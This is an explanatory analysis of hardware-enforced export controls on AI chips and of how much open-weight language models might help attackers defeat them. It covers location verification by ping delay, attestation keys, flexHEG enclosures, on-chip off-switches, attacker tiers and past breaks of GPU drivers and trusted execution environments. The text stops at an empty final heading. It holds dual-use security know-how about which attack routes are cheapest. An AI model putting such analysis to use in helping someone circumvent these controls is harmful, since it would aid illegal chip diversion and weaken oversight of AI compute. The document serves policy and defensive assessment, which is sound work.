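# Could open-weight AI models help users defeat hardware controls on AI compute?

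## What hardware controls on AI chips are, and what is asked of open models

Hardware-enforced compute controls restrict AI chips through functions in the chip, its firmware or its enclosure, rather than through law alone. "Compute" means processing power, and firmware is the low-level software stored on a device that starts and controls its hardware. If a chip reached a country where export law forbids shipping it, a hardware control would show that it had arrived or keep it from running. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and legislators and researchers have turned to hardware controls because smugglers keep evading the law. By December 2026, one such control, which checks where a chip is, was already in use and close to becoming a legal requirement.

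A control of this kind is useful roughly to the extent that it is hard to defeat. Defeating one takes skilled technical work, and AI models can now do some skilled technical work. Anyone can download certain capable models and run them privately. Anyone who plans to rely on a chip control therefore has a practical reason to ask how much such a model could help someone defeat it.

### Why chips are a point of control

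Training and running large AI models takes specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. Unlike data and algorithms, which are easy to copy and hard to trace, chips are physical goods that somebody has to manufacture, sell and plug in. Only a few companies produce them, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports that one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, made over 90 per cent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023.

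That control weakens after the sale. Chip designers often do not sell to the final user. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and each step is an opportunity for diversion, which means moving a legally sold chip to a user or country not allowed to have it. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), described this chain to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, which includes one estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. According to Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, has no reliable way of knowing where chips end up after the first export. Poor information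 also makes the rules less precise. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, describes chip export controls as hard to target well, and IAPS expects better tracking to reduce the need for bans on whole countries.

Some analysts doubt that chips will remain a point of control. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, enforcement gaps and a fast-growing grey market have already undermined the idea of a permanent chokepoint, and that people will circumvent any single point of control. Better algorithms limit what even a perfect chip control could achieve, since a developer who needs fewer chips is hurt less by losing them. The controls can still be useful in the meantime, and Chatham House itself expects export controls to remain a key tool.

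### Reporting controls and blocking controls

Proposals for hardware controls fall into two groups. Reporting controls give an authority information about where a chip is or what it does, and blocking controls stop or limit the chip.

| Control | What it does | Kind | What defeating it would achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Checks roughly where a chip is, usually from the time it takes to answer a trusted server | Reporting | The authority gets a false location, or none |
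| Workload reporting | Records what sort of computation a chip performs, such as a large training run | Reporting | The authority gets a false account of the work |
| Operating licence that expires | Lets a chip run for a set period, after which it needs a fresh signed permission | Blocking | The chip runs without permission |
| Limit on linking chips | Caps how many chips can work together as one machine | Blocking | The owner builds a larger cluster than the rules allow |
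| Off-switch | Lets the maker or an authority shut down or slow a chip from a distance | Blocking | The chip keeps running at full speed |

Some controls don't fit neatly into one group. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a function that could verify how a cluster of chips is wired together and, where regulations authorise it, also limit the number of chips in the cluster, so the same circuitry could both report and block. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* lists geofencing with satellite positioning and timed signals as a way to track a chip, but geofencing is a blocking control because it limits what a chip does inside and outside a boundary. Location data can also be used to block chips later. IAPS foresees regulators locking down or throttling chips in restricted places once the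 necessary on-chip mechanisms exist.

A diverted chip with only a reporting control works at full speed from the first day. Its holder needs to hide its location from the authority, or can simply accept being found out if the authority has no means of reaching the chip. A chip with a blocking control is unusable until the control fails. Errors are also more serious with a blocking control, because a faulty block can shut down a data centre, whereas a faulty location report leads only to an awkward letter to an honest customer. This partly explains why chipmakers and their foreign customers object much more strongly to off-switches than to tracking.

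Neither kind covers everything that export rules address. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* distinguishes three things an authority may want to verify: where a chip is, who acquires or uses it, and what it is used for. A chip that stays in an approved data centre in Singapore passes every location check, no matter who rents it.

### How a chip proves what it is

Most of these controls rely on attestation, in which a chip produces a cryptographically signed report of its identity and the software it runs, so that an outsider can trust this information. In outline, the manufacturer stores a secret number, the private key, inside each chip and keeps a matching public key. A server sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip combines that number with a digital summary of the firmware it has loaded, signs the result with its private key and returns it. The server checks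 the signature against the public key. An old answer can't be reused because the random number is new each time. The server should also be able to detect altered firmware, since any change to the firmware changes the summary.

The arrangement works only if the key stays secret. Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip could extract the key, which would let other equipment pass for the chip. Whoever holds a diverted chip has that access for as long as the extraction takes. This differs from most computer security, where the defender usually keeps the machine out of the attacker's physical reach.

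A tamper-resistant enclosure makes such interference hard. A weaker protection is a tamper-evident enclosure, which only shows signs of interference, like a broken seal on a medicine bottle. It therefore works only if an inspector checks it.

Attacks also differ in how many chips they can reach. A flaw in firmware shared by every chip of a given type may allow a reusable break, which can be used on thousands of chips with little extra effort. Per-chip work, such as opening an enclosure and altering what is inside, has to be repeated for every chip. A smuggler with ten thousand chips can afford an expensive reusable break, but even a modest amount of per-chip work may well be ruinous. AI models work on text and code, so they will probably help more with finding firmware flaws than with physical work on the chips.

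### Locating a chip by delay

Satellite positioning is poorly suited to data centres because the signals pass poorly through walls and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. The favoured method measures delay instead. A trusted computer at a known place, called a "landmark server", sends the chip a request, or ping, and times the chip's signed reply.

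Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, and no signal can outrun light. If *t* is the time between request and reply, the signal had to go out and come back within *t*, so the chip can be no further away than

distance ≤ (200 km per ms × *t*) / 2.

If the reply arrives within 10 ms, the chip is at most 200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 km from the server. The true distance is nearly always shorter, because cables do not run straight, network equipment adds delay, and the chip takes time to sign. If signing takes 2 ms, only 8 ms remain for travel, so the chip is within 800 km. A server that ignores these factors still gets a correct upper limit, but a looser one.

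Whether 1,000 km is precise enough depends on where the landmark server is. A circle of that radius around Singapore easily excludes mainland China. One around Hanoi would include much of southern China, and because the border is less than 200 km away, even a limit of 2 ms would be too loose there. Using several landmark servers narrows the area, since the chip has to lie inside every circle. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page in favour of tracking, puts the resulting accuracy at about 50 miles (80 km), which corresponds to a reply time of 0.8 ms. CSET's analysis, as reported in El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA*, finds that the method will hardly do better than about 20 km even in the best conditions. That is enough to identify the country in most places, but not to distinguish neighbouring data centres.

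A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow reply does not prove that it is far away, because a congested network can also cause the delay. A chip that is switched off, in storage or offline sends no reply at all. A slow or missing reply is therefore only a reason to investigate.

No signal can travel faster than light, so the distance part of the calculation is very reliable. But confirming that the right chip is responding, and that it is running the right software, depends on the key and the firmware rather than on physics. An attacker would therefore target those, with or without a model's help.

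### What exists in December 2026

Nvidia already offers a tool for tracking its chips. Reports in late 2025 described it as an optional software update that would estimate a chip's location using the security functions of Nvidia's newest chips and the delay in their communication with Nvidia's servers (TRT World, *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*). Nvidia named the product Fleet Intelligence and made it generally available in May 2026. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), customers install an open-source program on their servers. The program collects operating data, but cannot change anything, and sends the data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. It works with Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but adds cryptographic attestation only for the newer two generations, so its reports on Hopper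 chips depend more on the customer's server sending accurate data.

On 30 November 2026, days before its chief executive Jensen Huang was due before Congress, Nvidia made the previously optional Fleet Intelligence mandatory for certain neoclouds, cloud providers that specialise in AI computing, outside the US. They must run it so that they can show the Commerce Department which chips they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that Nvidia will check customers' sites after delivery. Coverage on that scale suggests the technology has moved beyond the laboratory. However, the figure is less than a quarter of the number of chips in the smuggling estimate above, and it does not measure how many diversions the tool has caught. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs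 overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed enforcement procedures or penalties. Nvidia also has not said when the requirement takes effect or exactly how it will verify location in an audit.

Fleet Intelligence is a reporting control, and so is any mechanism the Chip Security Act would require. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Act in May 2025, alongside a House version from members of both parties. The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require exported advanced AI chips to carry a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal diversion to countries such as China. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

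The mechanism required by the Chip Security Act could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic on-site audits would count, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). This blog post, by a self-described non-lawyer, quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026. The Commerce Department would choose the method and have up to a year to impose it, up from 180 days in the bill as introduced. If the department required only audits, the Act would create no hardware-enforced control for anyone to defeat.

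On 4 December 2026 Maggie Eastland reported for Bloomberg that Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to attach the Chip Security Act and two related bills to the annual defence authorisation bill. Her sources expected the text of the package within days, with minimal changes. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, but it has done so every year for half a century, so the Act was likely to become law.

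According to a clause quoted by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, nobody may read the bill as requiring mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as a kill switch or geofencing. The Fund says that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the quoted clause would still let a chipmaker add one voluntarily. The Argentine outlet Infobae notes that if a chip turns out to have been diverted, the bill provides no way to disable it.

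Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, wants to go further. In 2025 he told Reuters that he planned both to track chips and to keep them from booting up without a proper licence. The Act covers the tracking. Foster says he will introduce the rest in 2027, in a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced processor and make each chip verify its licence before connecting. This would be a true blocking control, but as of December 2026 he has only announced it and no text has been published. The two proposals are easily confused in press coverage that calls both "chip security".

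### The dispute over feasibility

Industry's main objection has been that tracking may not work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, wrote in March 2026 that the Act's tracking mandates were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster contradicted this in November, saying Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from an interview he gave to MIT Technology Review. Foster concedes that the representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, so his account is uncorroborated. Nvidia's own conduct is better evidence, because by making its customers run a location tool for government audits, the company has conceded that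 some form of location tracking can be built.

Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle either, because all the estimates are tiny next to the value of the chips, though they differ. IAPS judges that a purely software-based delay system would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer, citing IAPS, says the sum under $1 million covers only the firmware update, and that the system would also need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. A demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips used rented Google servers, which could lower the cost.

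The most thorough comparison of methods is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026. Feldgoise described its findings in his interview with Tavenner. The paper examines five types of methods, which are physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory-management tools, and geolocation, which includes the ping method. It counts a method as usable only if it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The others all fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate what each of the two methods would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario.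 The researchers still want to keep inspections as a supplement, especially for following up leads, and they say that ping-based checks have serious limitations.

Feldgoise names two benefits of location checks. They generate leads for investigators, and they make smuggling more expensive because smugglers have to spend resources circumventing or undermining the checks. He says it is unknowable how much smuggling the added expense would deter. If an AI model made circumvention cheaper, it would remove some of that deterrent, even if the checks worked as designed.

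### Open-weight models and uplift

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can be downloaded, run privately and modified. A hosted model can be reached only through the servers of its developer or another provider, who can monitor use and refuse requests. The two may be equally capable. But when someone runs an open-weight model privately, nobody else can see their questions or cut off their access, and a user with some skill can retrain the model to stop refusing certain tasks. The developer cannot recall the model once copies are circulating. A team working on a diverted chip would have good reason to value the privacy of an open-weight model.

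A model's uplift is how much better a person does with the model than without it. A model's test score doesn't measure uplift, because the model might solve a hard problem that its user would have solved anyway, or fail the whole problem but still save the user weeks on parts of it.

Openness accounts for only part of an open-weight model's uplift. The added uplift from openness is the part the user would lose if limited to hosted models, other tools and hired experts. As a hypothetical example, suppose a team would defeat a control in 10% of attempts with no model, 40% with an open-weight model, and 30% with hosted models and the specialists it could afford. The open-weight model then gives an uplift of 30 percentage points, of which 10 are the added uplift from openness. The team would keep the other 20 if the open-weight model were withheld.

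No published study appears to have tested how well a model, or a person using one, can defeat an AI chip's controls. The evidence has to come from related work on three separate questions.

- *Can a model do the relevant work?* Tests of models speak to this, including tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where attacks can be tried safely. Most such tests involve ordinary software, so their bearing on chips depends on how much of the work on a chip resembles it.
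- *Does the model help a person do it?* Only trials that compare people with and without a model can settle this. A capable model may add little for an expert and a great deal for a beginner, or give the beginner nothing but confident mistakes.
- *Does openness matter to that help?* Here the resources of the person matter as much as the model. A lone reseller with a few servers may have no expert to call and every reason to avoid a monitored service. A smuggling network that moves chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars can hire firmware engineers, and a state already employs them.

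## What security analysis says an attacker would need

How much a model could help an attacker depends on what the attacker lacks, which differs between a reseller, a smuggling network and a government. The people who design chip controls have described these attackers in some detail, though mostly without considering language models. Their descriptions provide a basis for listing what circumvention requires and assessing whether a model could provide each item.

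### Who the attacker is

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, distinguishes three settings in which a control might have to work. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and badly want to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend a lot but still don't want to be caught. In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend very heavily and don't care about being caught. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, by Aidan O'Gara and colleagues, adopts these definitions and adds that the user, whom most work on chip security tries to protect, may be the attacker here. According to CNAS, commercial versions of the relevant security features are typically not built to stop a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

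The settings differ in how much the attacker spends and how much the attacker fears discovery. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on verifying AI agreements, takes a rule for the second from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell: the risk of detection deters cheating when

chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain.

Suppose a data-centre operator could gain $20 million by secretly tampering with its chips, but would lose $400 million in business if caught. Any chance of detection above 5% should deter it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* notes that a covert attacker loses after being caught once, which reverses the usual problem in computer security, where the defender loses after one successful breach.

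The rule helps much more with approved data centres than with smuggled chips. An operator in Singapore with a good reputation and a supply contract could lose both, while someone who already holds diverted chips in a country that tolerates the trade has very little to lose unless the authority can switch the chips off. The same smuggling network may therefore be a covert attacker while the chips are in transit and an open one after they arrive.

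Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorts attackers into three tiers by resources. The lowest tier is commercial actors who want to avoid licence costs or reporting duties. Ansari expects them to attack mainly the logic of a control, such as its firmware or licence checks, and thinks existing techniques can in principle stop them. The middle tier is well-resourced groups outside government, which could also physically attack some chips with commercially available equipment. The top tier is states, which have laboratories that can take a chip apart and alter its circuits. Ansari considers it economically implausible even for a state to do this to thousands of chips one by one. The more serious danger from a state is a compromised supply chain, in which someone plants a weakness during design or manufacture and every chip in the production run carries it.

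Ansari concludes that protection can be imperfect as long as getting round a control costs the lower two tiers more than complying with it, and tampering by states leaves evidence. Both standards fit a licensed owner better than a smuggler. A buyer barred by export law cannot comply, so circumvention has to cost more than the buyer would gain by using the chips instead of an alternative, such as renting chips abroad. Inspectors are also unlikely ever to see a smuggled chip, so they would probably miss any evidence of tampering on it.

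### What the proposed designs should withstand

O'Gara and colleagues examine designs for reporting a chip's workload, checking its location, limiting how many chips work together and licensing its use. Their licensing design needs a signed licence, a meter that counts what the chip has done, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip once it has used up the licensed amount of computing. An attacker needs to defeat only one of the three, but must do so on every chip they want to use. With limits on linking chips, an attacker who can compromise just a few devices could use them as a bridge between clusters that are supposed to be separate, so even expensive tampering might be worthwhile.

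O'Gara and colleagues do not settle how secure any of these designs are. They say researchers still need to establish how well existing components resist this kind of attacker, because the components were designed for other threats. Much of the literature on tampering concerns smart cards and small controllers, whereas an AI chip draws hundreds of watts and combines several pieces of silicon in one package.

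*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the flexHEG, one of two more ambitious proposals. A flexHEG puts the AI chip in a protective enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which sees all data and instructions going in and out. The guarantee processor can sign statements about what the AI chip has done, and its owners or regulators can also set it to enforce rules. If sensors detect an attempt to open the enclosure, the device wipes its secret keys and can permanently disable the AI chip. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues want the device to resist even highly motivated states, since its main purpose would be to let rival governments check each other's AI development. They are confident that some version is feasible, but say that early versions may have to compromise on security.

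In the companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) found four devices on sale with the top rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older device from one of their two makers. These devices are cryptographic processors, and enclosing AI chips securely still poses unsolved problems. An AI chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which the enclosure has to release without letting tools in. The enclosure should also ideally stay sealed, but the chips inside sometimes fail.

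Petrie and Aarne think states can probably compromise the best enclosures available today. They add that it is difficult to estimate what each further device would cost the attacker, which is the figure that matters most for a control on large numbers of chips. If the first enclosure costs $10 million to defeat and each later one costs $100, the protection fails at scale, but if each later one costs $50,000, it may still work against anyone who needs thousands of chips.

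*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a blocking control that spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip, so there is no single enclosure to defeat. Each block performs a simple but essential operation. When the chip is switched on, a block has an allowance of zero. It generates a fresh random number, and an authority signs a licence valid only for that number. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance, which falls as the chip works. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops performing its operation and the chip's results become useless.

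This licensing scheme is roughly attestation in reverse, since the authority has to prove itself to the chip. In the main design, the chip therefore stores only a public key, so it holds no secret to extract. The secret that matters is the authority's signing key, because anyone who stole it could issue unlimited licences. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to cooperate in signing and using different keys for different batches of chips.

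The main attacker Petrie considers is a secret project outside government with about $1 billion and considerable hardware expertise, trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips. That budget allows $100,000 per chip for 10,000 chips, or $10,000 per chip for 100,000. Petrie's more ambitious aim is to withstand a state that attacks the chips openly. An attacker would have to disable most or all of a chip's redundant security blocks without damaging the chip around them, which multiplies the physical work. Redundancy gives much less protection against a logical flaw that all the blocks share, so Petrie recommends mixing several block designs that rely on different kinds of cryptography.

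Petrie allows about 40,000 transistors for each block, so 10,000 blocks would use 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100. Ansari doubts that the blocks can be this small once designers add defences that smart cards have long needed. The objection seems fair, but it affects how much of the chip the blocks would use more than whether they are feasible, since blocks five times as large would still use only 2.5% of the transistors. The problems that Petrie lists are harder to solve. The leading chip designers would have to cooperate, outsiders would need a way to trust the design, the manufacture and the handling of keys, and a faulty block could stop a legitimate customer's chip.

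None of this will be ready soon. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs deployed at scale by 2027, but in April 2026 Ansari still rated both designs as plausible but without working prototypes. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a version built into the chip would displace older hardware at the frontier of AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. Controls that run as software or firmware on existing chips can arrive much earlier, but these are also the controls for which an attacker can do most of the work at a computer.

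### What a circumvention effort takes

Defeating a chip control takes some mix of seven inputs. The ratings below are judgements based on what each input consists of, and nobody has measured them for AI chips.

| Input | What a language model could do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Published knowledge | Supply most of it | Models can find, explain and combine what is in print |
| Analysis and programming | Shorten the work | The work consists of text, code and data |
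| Secret keys or documents | Nothing directly | Somebody has to steal, buy or extract them |
| Sample chips | Nothing | They are physical goods |
| Laboratory equipment | Nothing, though it could help interpret results | Somebody has to buy, rent or already own it |
| Manual skill | Shorten the learning a little | Instructions do not replace practice |
| Concealment at scale | Help with paperwork | Buildings, staff and deliveries remain visible |

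Published knowledge is the easiest input for a model to supply. FlexHEGs would add to it, because the whole design is meant to be open so that rival states can audit it, and attackers could study it too. Details of other security hardware are often kept secret. Petrie and Aarne found little public information about how the top-rated enclosures resist tampering, and a model can't explain what nobody has published. Experts already know most of what has been published, so this kind of help should matter mainly to newcomers.

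A model would probably help most with analysis and programming, and how much it would help depends on its skill at these tasks, which has to be tested. Attackers could also get such help from other tools. O'Gara and colleagues mention that newer methods of inferring a chip's secrets from its physical behaviour already use machine learning, and Ansari cites automated tools that rediscovered flaws in small secure processors that people had previously found by hand. An attacker with access to such tools would lose less if open-weight language models were unavailable.

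An attacker who obtains the right secret can do without the other inputs. Petrie and Aarne discuss a defence in which tampering destroys data that the chip needs to operate. A sophisticated attacker would need to copy that data only once to unlock every device, and one disloyal employee of the manufacturer could leak it. Bribing that employee takes money and contacts, which a model doesn't provide. But a model might help someone break into the manufacturer's network instead, and the rating in the table would be too low for that attacker.

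An attacker's supply of sample chips matters because an enclosure that disables the chip when it senses tampering uses up one sample with each failed attempt. A reseller with eight chips would run out much sooner than a network with thousands of smuggled ones, and good advice from a model might spare the reseller a few failures.

Laboratory equipment is becoming easier to get. O'Gara and colleagues report that the microscopes used to image circuits and the instruments used to alter them are both getting cheaper, and chipmakers need similar methods to find manufacturing faults. But the chips are also getting harder to work on. Petrie notes that the smallest features of current AI chips are finer than most common circuit-editing tools can resolve. It is unclear which trend is stronger, but neither depends on the availability of open-weight models.

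Concealment gets harder with every chip. Suppose that each altered chip independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving the operation away, through a worker who talks or a unit sent back for repair. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.999ⁿ,

where *n* is the number of altered chips. For 100 chips this is about 10%, for 1,000 about 63%, and for 10,000 it is practically certain. Real risks are not independent, and a careful organisation would lower them, but a covert attacker who needs thousands of chips still has a problem that better technical advice barely touches. An open attacker doesn't have this problem at all.

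A model would probably help commercial actors the most, because they are short of specialists and they attack logic, where most of the work is analysis. A state or a $1 billion project is more likely to be short of secrets, laboratory time and access to the supply chain.

### What faster analysis can and cannot save

The share of analysis in a project limits how much time a model can save. If *A* is the number of weeks of analysis, *R* the weeks of everything else and *s* the speed-up of the analysis, and if the two follow one after the other, the project takes

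*A* / *s* + *R* weeks.

Computer engineers call this relationship Amdahl's law. Two hypothetical projects, each taking 100 weeks without a model, show how much the time a model saves depends on the mix of tasks.

| Invented project | Analysis | Other work | Total with analysis five times as fast | Total with instant analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half analysis | 50 weeks | 50 weeks | 10 + 50 = 60 weeks | 50 weeks |
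| Mostly analysis | 90 weeks | 10 weeks | 18 + 10 = 28 weeks | 10 weeks |

In the first project, even instant analysis could at most halve the total time, because the team would still have to obtain chips, book equipment and carry out the physical work. In the second, a fivefold speed-up in analysis would cut the total time by almost three-quarters. An attack on firmware is probably more like the second project and an attack on a sealed enclosure more like the first, although no published breakdown of the time exists for either kind of attack.

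An attacker who finishes sooner can use the chips for longer. O'Gara and colleagues assume that an AI chip has a working life of about three years, or 156 weeks, and suggest that this limits the damage from a successful attack. If the project starts when the chips enter service, an attack that takes 100 weeks leaves 56 weeks of use, one that takes 60 weeks leaves 96, and one that takes 28 weeks leaves 128. A control that only delays an attacker can still be useful, but faster analysis makes it less so.

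After the research project, an attacker must still apply the break to each chip. If the break is reusable and takes one minute per chip, applying it to 10,000 chips takes about 167 hours. If each chip needs two hours of physical work, the total is 20,000 hours, regardless of what advice is available.

Spending two hours on each of 10,000 chips would take ten person-years, at 2,000 working hours a year. That would not necessarily stop a large operation. A network moving hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips could easily pay for it if the work were simple. The work would be a much bigger obstacle if it tied up scarce equipment, since one machine running day and night would need about 2.3 years to process all 10,000 chips. If the procedure also ruined one chip in ten, the attacker would lose 1,000 of them. Petrie's security blocks are intended to increase the work required. If each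 chip had 1,000 blocks and each block took a hypothetical one minute, 10,000 chips would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 person-years.

Defenders can sometimes stop a reusable break from working. FlexHEGs could require firmware updates at regular intervals, such as every three months, and stop the chip if the owner does not install them. Attackers would then soon lose the use of a repaired flaw, unless the break also let the owner avoid updates. Flaws in the circuits generally cannot be fixed this way. Defenders also have to learn of a flaw before they can fix it, which is harder if the attackers found it with a privately run open-weight model.

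### If the tasks are not fixed

The arithmetic so far assumes that a model only speeds up the tasks an attacker would do without one. This assumption is the weakest part of the argument, because people choose a method based on how much effort it takes, and a model could change which method is easiest.

The project that is half analysis might have a second route to the same result that consists almost entirely of studying code, with 200 weeks of analysis and 10 weeks of other work. Without a model, nobody would choose this route, because it would take 210 weeks instead of 100. With analysis five times as fast, it would take 40 + 10 = 50 weeks, while the original would take 60. Above a speed-up of 3.75, the second route is faster, so the attacker does better to skip nearly all the laboratory work, and the lower limit of 50 weeks no longer applies. This requires no original idea from the model,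 only enough speed to make a known but tedious route practical. A model that did find a new route, or a way to cut the physical work from two hours per chip to ten minutes, would change these estimates further.

Whether a second route exists depends on the chip, because analysis can't find a flaw in a control whose logic is sound. Petrie and Aarne report that Nvidia appears to have formally verified the security logic on the small processors inside its GPUs, meaning it proved mathematically that the code meets its specification. Such a proof excludes many errors, but it doesn't cover a mistake in the specification or a physical attack that makes the circuit misbehave. An attacker facing better logic has to rely more on the inputs that a model can't supply.

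The assumption can also fail in the other direction, because a speed-up is defined only for a team that would eventually have succeeded alone. A reseller with no firmware engineer may never succeed without a model, so what matters is whether the model makes success possible at all.

Defenders can also use models to search for flaws, and they can start before the chip exists. But designers have to settle a chip's circuits before manufacture, and Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding a control to all the leading designs takes one to four years. The chip then spends perhaps three more years in service. An attacker in the last of those years can use any open-weight model available by then, while the circuits still reflect what the designers could check several years earlier.

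## How hardware restrictions have failed and how chip rules are evaded today

Nobody has publicly tested the newest chip controls against a determined attacker, so we can only estimate their strength. Older restrictions on chips and servers have faced real attackers, who defeated some of them at low cost. People who smuggle AI chips have money and a strong motive, and so far they have relied mostly on false documents, intermediaries and warehouses.

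### Restrictions that engineers and researchers broke

The closest precedent for a limit on linking AI chips is a restriction Nvidia placed on its gaming cards. GPUs work together faster if they can exchange data directly instead of through the server's main processor, and Nvidia reserved this ability for its data-centre products. On the RTX 4090, a gaming card common in university laboratories, the restriction was in the driver, the software a computer uses to operate the card, rather than in the circuits. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) describes how Tiny Corp, a startup that builds AI computers, analysed the driver and published a modified version without the restriction. The card had gone on sale in late 2022, so the restriction lasted less than two years.

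Tiny Corp broke the restriction through programming, with no physical work on the chip. Anyone with the card could download the resulting driver. Nvidia could change its later drivers, but it couldn't recall the published one or make owners update. Gupta and colleagues suggest that such drivers could make Chinese data centres built from gaming cards more effective, though this is a possibility rather than an observed use. Nvidia probably meant the restriction to separate two product lines, not to withstand a hostile state, so a control enforced by the chip's own signed firmware should be harder to remove.

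Researchers have also defeated the stronger protections on server processors. Intel and AMD sell processors with trusted execution environments, protected modes meant to keep a customer's data secret even from whoever runs the server. The customer relies on attestation to confirm that the protection is on. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that they could defeat these modes through a physical attack on the server's memory. They used ordinary electronics that cost less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025), and in some cases obtained the secret attestation keys of fully updated machines. With such keys, they could compromise the matching protection on Nvidia's GPUs and run AI workloads without it.

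The loss of attestation keys is the most worrying part for chip controls. Someone who physically extracts a key from one server may be able to use it to produce valid attestations for many others until the maker revokes it. But the researchers took the keys from Intel and AMD processors. They did not show that anyone can extract the key inside an Nvidia GPU, which location verification would use.

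The earliest affected Intel processors went on sale at the start of 2023, so a little under three years passed before anyone publicly broke their protection. Someone might have broken it sooner with more effort. Intel (2025) notes that the work extended an earlier attack by the same researchers on an older generation of processors and memory. Most of what the team had learned evidently carried over, so a customer who had bought newer servers to escape the earlier attack would have been protected only briefly.

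AMD wrote in its notice, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), that it planned no mitigation because the product is not designed to resist physical attacks, and Intel took the same position. This is defensible for cloud computing, where customers can usually trust the provider to keep the hardware physically secure, but it would be a poor basis for a control on smuggled chips, because the people holding them have physical access.

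AMD did repair another flaw that academics reported in the same family of protections. According to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, the flaw could allow an attacker with physical access to run unauthorised code on the small processor that manages security. AMD considered this out of scope too, yet on 2 December 2025 it released firmware updates for several lines of server processors, the oldest on sale since 2021. AMD probably treated this flaw differently because it was in the firmware, which an update can correct, rather than in the server's memory system, which an update can't rebuild.

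Even this fix depends on the owner, because AMD can only recommend that customers install it, and someone trying to defeat a control has good reason to keep the flawed version. With a reporting control, the authority could refuse to trust any chip whose attestation shows old firmware, which would at least identify the chip as suspect. A blocking control would need something stronger, such as the compulsory updates proposed for flexHEGs.

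These three failures don't show how often hardware restrictions fail. Researchers publish their successes, and restrictions that resist attack rarely make the news, as with the four top-rated cryptographic devices that nobody has publicly broken. Successful attacks may also go unreported, because a smuggler or an intelligence agency that broke a control would keep quiet about it. The cases do show that the price of equipment can be a very poor guide to how hard an attack is. The $1,000 bought parts, but the work also took a team of specialists, six of whom AMD thanks by name. If a language model can replace some of that expertise, cheap equipment becomes a more serious problem. A model could most plausibly have done a large share of the work in the Tiny Corp case, which was all software.

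### How restricted chips reach China

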